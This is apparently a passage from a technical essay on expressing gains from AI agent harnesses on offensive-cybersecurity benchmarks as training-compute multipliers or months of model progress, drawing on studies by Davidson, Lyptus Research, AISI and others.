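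Davidson and colleagues made a similar calculation in percentage points for LATS on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with plain prompts, and LATS scored 39 points higher than the simpler ReAct harness. The multiplier is then 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain because the slope comes from only two models. The slope also comes from plain prompting, while the gain is between two harnesses, and compute might help by a different amount in ReAct.

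### Why security gains are hard to convert

The formula needs the training compute of at least two models, which leading developers rarely publish. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in Codex on 104 web-security challenges from XBOW. The newer models did substantially better, but outsiders can't turn that improvement into b without knowing each model's training compute. A tester who guesses that one model had ten times the compute of another, when the true ratio was three, could calculate a multiplier of 49 when the correct value is about 6.

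Reinforcement learning after pretraining makes the compute figure harder to interpret, even when it is public. In this training, the model practises tasks and the developer reinforces whatever led to success. Practice on hacking tasks could raise security scores far more than the same compute spent on pretraining. If a tester attributes the whole difference in scores between two models to their total compute, b will be too high and the multiplier too low.

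Davidson and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting post-training as an enhancement. They estimate that post-training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, improved human preference ratings as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would have, while using about 0.3% of the original compute. But a tester who has only the finished model cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of the original training.

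Post-training may also affect the harness gain. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that training models as coding agents teaches them to do some of the harness's work, such as recovering from failed steps. If so, the harness gain would depend more on post-training than on model size. Post-training can also make a model work better in one harness than in others. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, models solved 53.5–57.9% of programming tasks in the harness that had produced their training examples, but 19.0–28.0% in a different one. A compute multiplier for switching between those two harnesses would mostly reflect which one the developer had used in training.

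Small models cause another problem, because they often solve almost nothing on security tests. Zhuo and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3 in EnIGMA+, before giving them any security training:

| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | 41.8% | 60.4% | 65.9% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 tasks) | 1.6% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 5.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |

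On Cybench, the smallest and largest models each solved two tasks, so the slope b between them is zero and the formula is undefined. On NYU CTF Bench, the models solved three, five and nine tasks, which is too few to estimate b reliably.

Only InterCode-CTF gives a usable slope, and that slope varies widely with the models compared. If all three models were trained on the same amount of text, their compute is proportional to their size. The slope is then about 3.1 between the two smaller models, 0.66 between the two larger ones and 1.6 overall. With these slopes, the invented harness gain of 0.847 would convert to a multiplier of about 1.9, 19 or 3.3, respectively.

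The multiplier can also change with the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could also ask how much less compute a model would need with the enhancement to match the original score. The two answers agree only if the enhancement is worth the same multiple at every scale. Suppose that b is 0.5 in the old harness and 1 in the new one, because larger models make better use of the new harness. For a model whose score rises from 30% to 50% in the new harness, reaching 50% in the old harness would take about 49 times the compute. But a model with one seventh of the compute would score 30% in the new harness. Both figures describe the same harness gain, so a report needs to state which one it uses.

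Separate multipliers can't simply be multiplied together either. Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining enhancements, although they had too little data to test this. The results for CTFAgent fit their expectation. If b were 1, its improved environment alone would be worth about 6.5 times the compute, and its database of techniques alone about 7.8 times. The product is about 51, but the two together would be worth only about 28 times the compute.

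Finally, a harness may help with only one kind of task. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), better tools raised GPT-5.2's score on the XBOW challenges from 54 to 68 but made no difference on GOAD, a practice network of several machines, where the agent still took over only two. The multiplier is well above 1 on XBOW and exactly 1 on GOAD. More training compute would probably have helped on both, so the XBOW multiplier doesn't show that the tools made GPT-5.2 equivalent to a larger model in general.

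### An experiment that could measure it

The best way to measure the multiplier would be to run every model in an open-weight family of at least four sizes in both an old and a new harness. The developer would need to have published each model's parameter count and number of training tokens, because training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Testers could then calculate b from the scores in the old harness and d from the difference between the harnesses at each size. If d changed with size, they could report a multiplier for each size instead of one overall.

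Every run should use the same tasks, number of attempts and token budget, and the models should have had similar post-training. Some tasks should be easy enough for the smallest model to solve, and some hard enough that the largest does not solve them all. Testers should convert the gain for one of the smaller models. They could then use the larger ones to find how much training compute it takes to reach the same score in the old harness, without extrapolating beyond the family.

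No published study appears to have done this on security tasks. Zhuo and colleagues come closest, having tested three model sizes in one harness. Running the same three models on the 91 InterCode-CTF tasks in InterCode's original loop would take only 273 attempts and would supply the missing results for a second harness. Three sizes would still leave b uncertain, but the result would be the first direct estimate.

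Their results already give a multiplier for fine-tuning. After training on hacking transcripts, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 59 InterCode-CTF tasks, compared with 55 for the untrained 14-billion model and 60 for the untrained 32-billion model. If compute is proportional to model size, fine-tuning had the same effect as multiplying the original training compute by between 1.75 and 4. This estimate is much firmer than one based on models from different families, although a repeat run could easily change the counts by a few tasks.

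*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports a similar experiment outside security, with five harnesses and four small models. Three of the models were Qwen3.5 versions with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters, and the fourth came from another family. In each of the 18 tasks, the agent had to produce files that a program could check. Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built for small models, had the highest average of the five harnesses at every size.

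However, Wang and Huang could not tell whether harnesses matter more or less as models get larger. One harness required a reply format that the small models could not produce, which made the differences between harnesses seem to grow with model size. At the largest size, Mingbird and another harness both had perfect scores on eight tasks, which made the differences seem to shrink.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether a larger model can replace a harness by training models to imitate a teacher that used one. Models the same size as the teacher could not match it, even with more training data, but sufficiently large ones matched and then exceeded it. This supports the idea behind the multiplier, although the larger models learned directly from the teacher's behaviour, which ordinary pretraining would not provide.

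### What the improvement costs

The multiplier measures how much an enhancement helps and does not account for its cost. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Ten times as much compute would cost about $500 million at the same prices, while a harness that improved results on some benchmark by the same amount might need no training. Far more people can therefore build a harness than train a leading model. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers add a safety buffer, so that protective measures apply before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

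The harness can still be the more expensive choice for someone who uses the model often. Under the usual rule for efficient training, a developer with ten times the compute trains a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. Each token from that model costs roughly 3.2 times as much to generate, whereas LATS multiplied the running cost by about 80. A company with millions of tasks might therefore prefer the larger model, but an attacker who needs only one success would probably choose the harness.

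*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker without outside help or a stronger model could improve a hacking agent using eight H100 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36. The initial agent, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in an existing CTF harness, solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks with one attempt of up to 20 rounds at each. The best method raised this to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

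In that method, the model rewrites its own instructions after each failed attempt. But most of the gain seems to come from trying again. Based on Wei and colleagues' counts of failed tasks, the agent solved an average of 29.3 of the 36 tasks after ten attempts with rewritten instructions, and 29.0 after ten ordinary attempts. After fewer attempts, rewriting helped somewhat more, but never by more than about one task.

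Another method improved the harness itself. The model generated new ways of organising the agent's work and tested them on 54 separate tasks, using about 2 GPU-hours per round. After two rounds, the average number of failures in a single attempt fell from 16.2 to 13.2, and the agent no longer failed by replying in the wrong format. This gain is much smaller, but the attacker uses the compute once and can reuse the new harness on other tasks, whereas repeated attempts need extra compute on every task.

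Repeated attempts also require a target that the attacker can reset or copy. Wei and colleagues give the example of a login page that locks an account after several failures. Against such a target, an attacker would have to improve the agent beforehand, so the small gain from the new harness would be a better guide than the 40%.

Wei and colleagues tested only one model, so their results give no estimate of the slope b and cannot be converted into a compute multiplier. Even with that estimate, reporting the 40% gain without the compute used to run it would be misleading, because the gain compares one attempt with many.

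Dhakal and colleagues' results show that accounting for running cost can greatly reduce the multiplier. With GPT-5, one pass through the 104 XBOW challenges solved 70 in Codex for about $28 and 57 in OpenCode for about $12. If b were 1, switching from OpenCode to Codex would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 3.4. But two passes in OpenCode together solved 67 challenges for about $24. With those two passes as the baseline, the multiplier for Codex falls to about 1.3.

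Spending more per attempt can produce a multiplier even when the harness does not change. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on 39 Cybench tasks. The model solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. If b were 1, raising the limit would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 4.9. The average cost per solved task rose from $1.03 to $1.45, but the additional solutions cost about $4.60 each.

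*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes dividing a harness gain into three parts: overfitting to the tasks used in development, the effect of extra inference compute, and a remainder. The remainder is an upper limit on the improvement that would carry over to new tasks. Converting only the remainder would give a fairer multiplier for the harness's design. Testers who convert the whole gain should at least report the number of attempts and the cost per task in both harnesses and, where possible, a second multiplier measured at equal spending.

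## Expressing a harness gain as months of model progress

Few people have a feel for what seven times the training compute means, and developers rarely publish the figures needed to calculate it. Release dates are public, so months are an easier unit. A harness gain of six months means that an existing model in the new harness scores as well as a model released six months later would score in the old one. There are at least four ways to calculate the number:

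- **Two curves:** plot scores against release dates for each harness and measure the horizontal distance between the curves.
- **Doublings:** count how many times the new harness doubles the model's time horizon, and multiply by the doubling time of the best models.
- **Matching model:** find the first newer model that reaches the improved score in the old harness, and subtract the release dates.
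- **Compute growth:** divide the logarithm of the compute multiplier by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient training methods.

Each method compares the size of a gain with the speed of model progress. If the new harness adds d to the log-odds of success, and the best models gain s per month in the old harness, then

months = d / s

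The hypothetical harness that raised a score from 30% to 50% had a d of 0.847. That equals about 8 months of model progress if models gain 0.1 per month, and about 4 months if they gain 0.2. Assuming a faster trend can therefore halve the estimate in months for the same harness.

### Forecasts for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published forecasts that allow the two-curve comparison on Cybench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix. They ran 17 models in a simple harness with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and capped each attempt at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For a second curve, they added the best public leaderboard scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a better harness nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, from about 33% in their harness to 62.2% in the best public one.

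Pimpale and colleagues first use a straight line to predict the best models' Chatbot Arena ratings from their release dates, then an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from those ratings. Chatbot Arena ratings are based on people's votes for which of two models gave the better answer. When Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on past results, this one came second, but the most accurate method needed benchmark scores that many leading models lacked.

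| Forecast | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness, January 2026 | 55% | 54% |
| Best public harness, January 2026 | 66% | 87% |
| Simple harness reaches 90% | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| Best public harness reaches 90% | December 2026 | March 2026 |
| Distance between the curves at 90% | 6 months | 22 months |

Pimpale and colleagues think the gap on Cybench was small because far fewer people had tried to improve harnesses for it. If so, the 6-month gap mostly reflects how little work had gone into Cybench harnesses by early 2025, and is weak evidence of how much a harness can add on security tasks. The gap may also be underestimated because the curve for the best harnesses includes the scores from the simple harness, which probably lower the curve.

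Progress on Cybench was much faster than either forecast. AI World reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solves all of Cybench on the first attempt. The best models therefore passed 90% at least eight months earlier than forecast for the best harnesses and at least 14 months earlier than forecast for the simple harness. April 2026 was the start of the 95% interval for the best harnesses, which ran to April 2029. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the growing use of compute at run time and might be too cautious.

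The error was larger than the 6-month gap the forecasts were supposed to show. The gap could still be right, since both curves use the same line to relate release date to rating and could be late by a similar amount. Checking the gap would require the date when a model first reached 90% in the simple harness. Mythos Preview also solved AISI's longest CTFs in a simple harness, so simple harnesses were probably not far behind by then.

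### GPT-5.3 Codex with five times the tokens

Time horizons allow a conversion even when nobody has drawn a second curve. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, record which tasks the model solves, and fit a curve such as

log-odds of success = β × log₂(H / t)

where t is the expert's time, H is the model's 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%.

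Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, applied this method to 291 security tasks in 2026, using seven benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench, Cybench and CyberGym. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates. Clark (2026) quotes the report's main results in *Import AI 452*. The horizon of the best models doubled every 9.8 months from 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex reached a horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours.

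These horizons come from runs with 2 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours with 10 million. The conversion to months is then

log₂(10.5 / 3.1) = 1.76 doublings

1.76 × 5.7 = 10 months, or 1.76 × 9.8 = 17 months

The 10-month figure suits a model from February 2026 better, because the slower trend goes back to GPT-2. Even 10 months may be too many. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 were above both trend lines, so recent progress may have been faster than a doubling every 5.7 months.

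Some of the 1.76 doublings may also come from extra attempts. Lyptus apparently re-ran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, which gave the model a second chance at them. If the model had a 50% chance on each attempt at a 3-hour task, a second attempt with the original 2 million tokens would have raised its success rate on these tasks to 75%. If it always solved half of them and never solved the other half, a second attempt would have added nothing. Re-running the same failures with 2 million tokens would show which case is closer to the truth.

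The 10.5-hour horizon is also an extrapolation, since the longest tasks in the study appear to take an expert about 7 hours. It depends on the fitted curve holding for tasks longer than any the model was given.

An earlier study shows how much the horizon depends on the tasks and the set-up. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, doubling about every 5 months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, a tenth of what Lyptus measured. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), a plan for follow-up work, lists single-shot testing among the first study's limitations. The doubling times found by Peters and Lyptus are much closer than the horizons. Multiplying every model's horizon by ten does not change the doubling time, so a conversion based on doublings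 is less sensitive to the choice of tasks than the horizon is.

### AISI's shorter doubling time

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon on its own security tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The table shows how many months of model progress Lyptus's gain of 1.76 doublings would equal under different trends. Only the first two trends come from the tasks on which Lyptus measured the gain.

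| Trend | Doubling time | Value of 1.76 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 17 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 10 months |
| AISI, estimate from November 2025 | 8 months | 14 months |
| AISI, estimate from February 2026 | 4.7 months | 8 months |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months | 7 months |

AISI and Lyptus used different tasks. Lyptus drew on published benchmarks, which newer models may have seen in training, and some of its tasks take an expert only seconds. AISI used its own suite, in which the longest task takes 12 hours. Experts completed over a third of AISI's tasks under timed conditions, and the times for the rest are estimates.

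AISI also reports the horizon at 80% reliability. In the equation above, the 80% horizon is H × 2^(−1.386/β), because the log-odds of an 80% success rate are 1.386. If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. AISI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't be compared directly with Lyptus's 50% horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. If β stays constant, the doubling time is the same at both levels, and AISI's November estimate was 8 months for both.

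The budgets of 2 and 2.5 million tokens are too similar to explain much of the difference. The period each trend covers probably matters more. AISI's trend starts with the first reasoning models in late 2024, while Lyptus's faster trend also includes models from earlier that year, such as Claude 3 Opus. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, a later starting point gives a shorter doubling time.

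A better conversion takes the gain and the trend from the same institution and the same kind of task. In an AISI experiment, one recent model's 80% time horizon on CTFs rose about sixfold when the token cap was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million. That is 2.6 doublings, or 12 months of progress at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. At AISI's November estimate of 8 months, the same gain would have equaled 21 months. Revising the doubling time over three months therefore changed the result by about 9 months, which is more than the whole gap that Pimpale and colleagues forecast on Cybench.

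The token budget had a fairly similar effect in the two experiments. Each doubling of the budget added about 0.6 doublings of the horizon in AISI's experiment and about 0.76 in Lyptus's. Most of the difference in months therefore comes from the trends used to convert the horizon gains.

### The first newer model with the same score

Subtracting release dates requires no fitted trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses this method to measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are behind closed ones. It compares two open models with earlier closed models on 70 narrow tasks and on cyber ranges. The models get 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the narrow tasks and up to 100 million on the ranges. The table includes the results for The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network.

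| Open model | Test | Comparison with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

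The lag for GLM-5.2 nearly doubles from one test to the other, so a gap in months depends on the benchmark, just as a gap in percentage points does. AISI trusts the narrow tasks more because it has many of them but only a few cyber ranges.

Other studies give similar lags. Clark quotes Lyptus's estimate that GLM-5 lags by 5.7 months, the time one doubling takes on Lyptus's recent trend. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on finding and fixing software flaws, finds that open models match closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about 8 months later (range 5.4 to 10.0 months).

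The lag between open and closed models is useful for judging the size of a harness gain. If a new harness gives an open model the equivalent of 4 to 7 months of progress, that model can match the best closed models as they perform in the old harness. On CyberGym, Tencent's system raised GLM-5.1 just above the score reported for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview ran without Tencent's system, so the result does not mean that open models had caught up. AISI found the same matching pairs of open and closed models when it gave both sides 50 million tokens on a larger set of 96 tasks, so a larger budget for everyone did not close the gap.

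The gap is smaller for an attacker or defender with a fixed budget. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the money for one Opus run would cover about 70 DeepSeek runs. AISI also did no special work to improve the open models' results, and says it probably underestimates those models slightly.

The same method gives an estimate for depthfirst's harness, which used GPT-5, a model released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly matched the harness's CyberGym score in November, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed it in February 2026. The harness was therefore worth between three and six months of model progress, measured against these two Claude models. The estimate is loose because there was no common reference harness.

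The method gives only a minimum number of months when no newer model has reached the system's score in a reference harness. This is the case for TrendAI's system, which scored 97% on CyberGym.

The lag in months can also shrink without open models getting closer in ability. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed models through most of 2025, compared with 4 to 7 months now. If the doubling time had fallen from 8 months to 4.7 over the same period, the gap would have gone from 0.75–1.25 doublings to about 0.85–1.5, and the lag would be shorter only because closed models had improved faster. If the 4.7-month doubling time already applied throughout 2025, as AISI's later estimate implies, the earlier gap was 1.3–2.1 doublings and has narrowed. Harness gains have the same problem, since a harness that always adds one doubling equals fewer months of progress whenever models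 improve faster.

### From a compute multiplier to months

A compute multiplier M becomes a number of months through the formula

months = 12 × log(M) / log(g)

where g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubled about every 9 months, or 2.5-fold per year. At that rate, a multiplier of 7 corresponds to 25 months.

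That is probably far too long, because developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. If, for illustration, better training methods add another factor of 3 per year, effective compute grows about 7.6-fold per year, and the multiplier of 7 corresponds to 11.5 months. The 2022 estimate is also old, and a different growth rate today would change the result again.

Taking the logarithm makes the uncertainty range look narrower. In the invented comparison with 100 attempts in each harness, the multiplier was between about 2 and 27, which converts to 4 to 20 months. Halving the slope b raises the multiplier from 7 to 49 but only doubles the result in months, from 11.5 to 23. MIT FutureTech uses the same formula, with price in place of compute, to equate a hundredfold lower price with two years of progress.

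This conversion gives the same answer as the two curves only if effective compute accounts for all of the progress in the old harness. That is unlikely on security tasks because training on hacking exercises can also raise scores. Newer models would then match the harness gain sooner than the formula predicts.

### Harness gains inside the trend line

The rate of model progress should exclude harness improvements, but many published trends include them. Suppose the best reported horizon doubles three times in a year, twice because of better models and once because of better harnesses. On this trend, a new harness that adds one doubling would appear to equal 4 months of model progress, but better models alone would take 6 months to add it. The conversion is circular because the trend already includes harness gains, which makes the estimate in months too low.

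The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Both curves are straight lines in log-odds, so we can estimate their monthly speeds from the January 2026 forecasts and the dates for reaching 90%. The table uses each speed to convert the January 2026 gap into months.

| Gap in January 2026 | Speed from the simple harness | Speed from the best public harnesses |
|---|---|---|
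| Cybench, 55% to 66% | 4 months | 3 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, 54% to 87% | 20 months | Roughly 12 months |

The last figure is especially approximate because it depends on two dates only two months apart. Even so, the same gain on SWE-bench Verified equals roughly 8 fewer months of model progress when the trend comes from leaderboards, where harnesses were improving along with the models.

Using one simple harness for every model avoids this problem but can create the opposite one. If the simple harness lowers newer models' scores more than older models' scores, progress looks slower than it is, and the conversion gives too many months. In an extreme case on CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 originally scored below the older Opus 4.1 in the CORE-Agent harness. Progress between those two models was therefore negative, and no number of months at that rate would match Opus 4.5's score in Claude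 Code.

Token budgets probably have a milder version of the same effect, since AISI found that recent models gain more from extra tokens. Suppose the best model from a year before GPT-5.3 Codex would have gained nothing from having 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. With 2 million tokens, the horizon doubles 2.1 times in that year at Lyptus's rate. With 10 million, it would double 3.9 times, or once every 3.1 months. GPT-5.3 Codex's gain of 1.76 doublings would then equal 5.5 months of progress instead of 10.

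Finding the real number would require running the older models with 10 million tokens as well. The Decoder reports that Lyptus's researchers see the result as a sign that they are underestimating the rate of progress. AISI says that raising the caps changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

Running both models in both harnesses gives a speed of model progress for each harness. In the invented two-by-two table from the start, the new harness raises the old model's score from 20% to 50%. If the two models came out six months apart, this gain is worth 10.8 months at the speed measured in the old harness and exactly 6 months at the speed measured in the new one. The first number is how long users of the old harness would have to wait for a model that scores 50% in it. The second suits people who would use the new harness anyway and want to compare its effect with the model progress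 they would see in it.

### Saturated tests, uneven releases and wide intervals

Time horizons stop measuring improvement when models solve nearly every task. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview already solves them all. A better harness could make that model much more capable of longer attacks without changing its score on any of the six.

A harder test can still give a coarse scale. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If a new harness let GPT-5.6 Sol solve the range, the matching-model method would credit the harness with all the months between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The estimate would be the same whether or not GPT-5.6 Sol had come close before.

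Models are also released at irregular intervals, so a harness gain made just before the launch of a strong model seems to be worth fewer months than the same gain made just after it. Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI placed 7 months ahead of the trend, could cut such an estimate by more than half a year. A release date can be ambiguous, because selected partners had access to Mythos Preview when the public did not. *SoK* puts the open model GLM 5.3 four months behind, counting from the start of partner access. AISI also got clearly better results from a later version of Mythos Preview under the same name, so one release date can cover models of different ability.

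The intervals around individual horizons are often wider than the harness gains. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes, a range of 2.2 doublings, or about 9 months at a doubling time of 4.2 months. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's trend for 2025 depended on just 14 tasks with estimated lengths of one to four hours. Much of this error cancels when testers run the same model on the same tasks in two harnesses, but the error in the doubling time does not.

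AISI recalculated its doubling time leaving out one model at a time and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, Lyptus's 1.76 doublings would equal 7 to 9 months of model progress. This range leaves out most of the uncertainty, since AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months only three months earlier. It is safer to report that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon became 3.4 times as long with five times the tokens, and then to give the equivalent in months separately for each trend.
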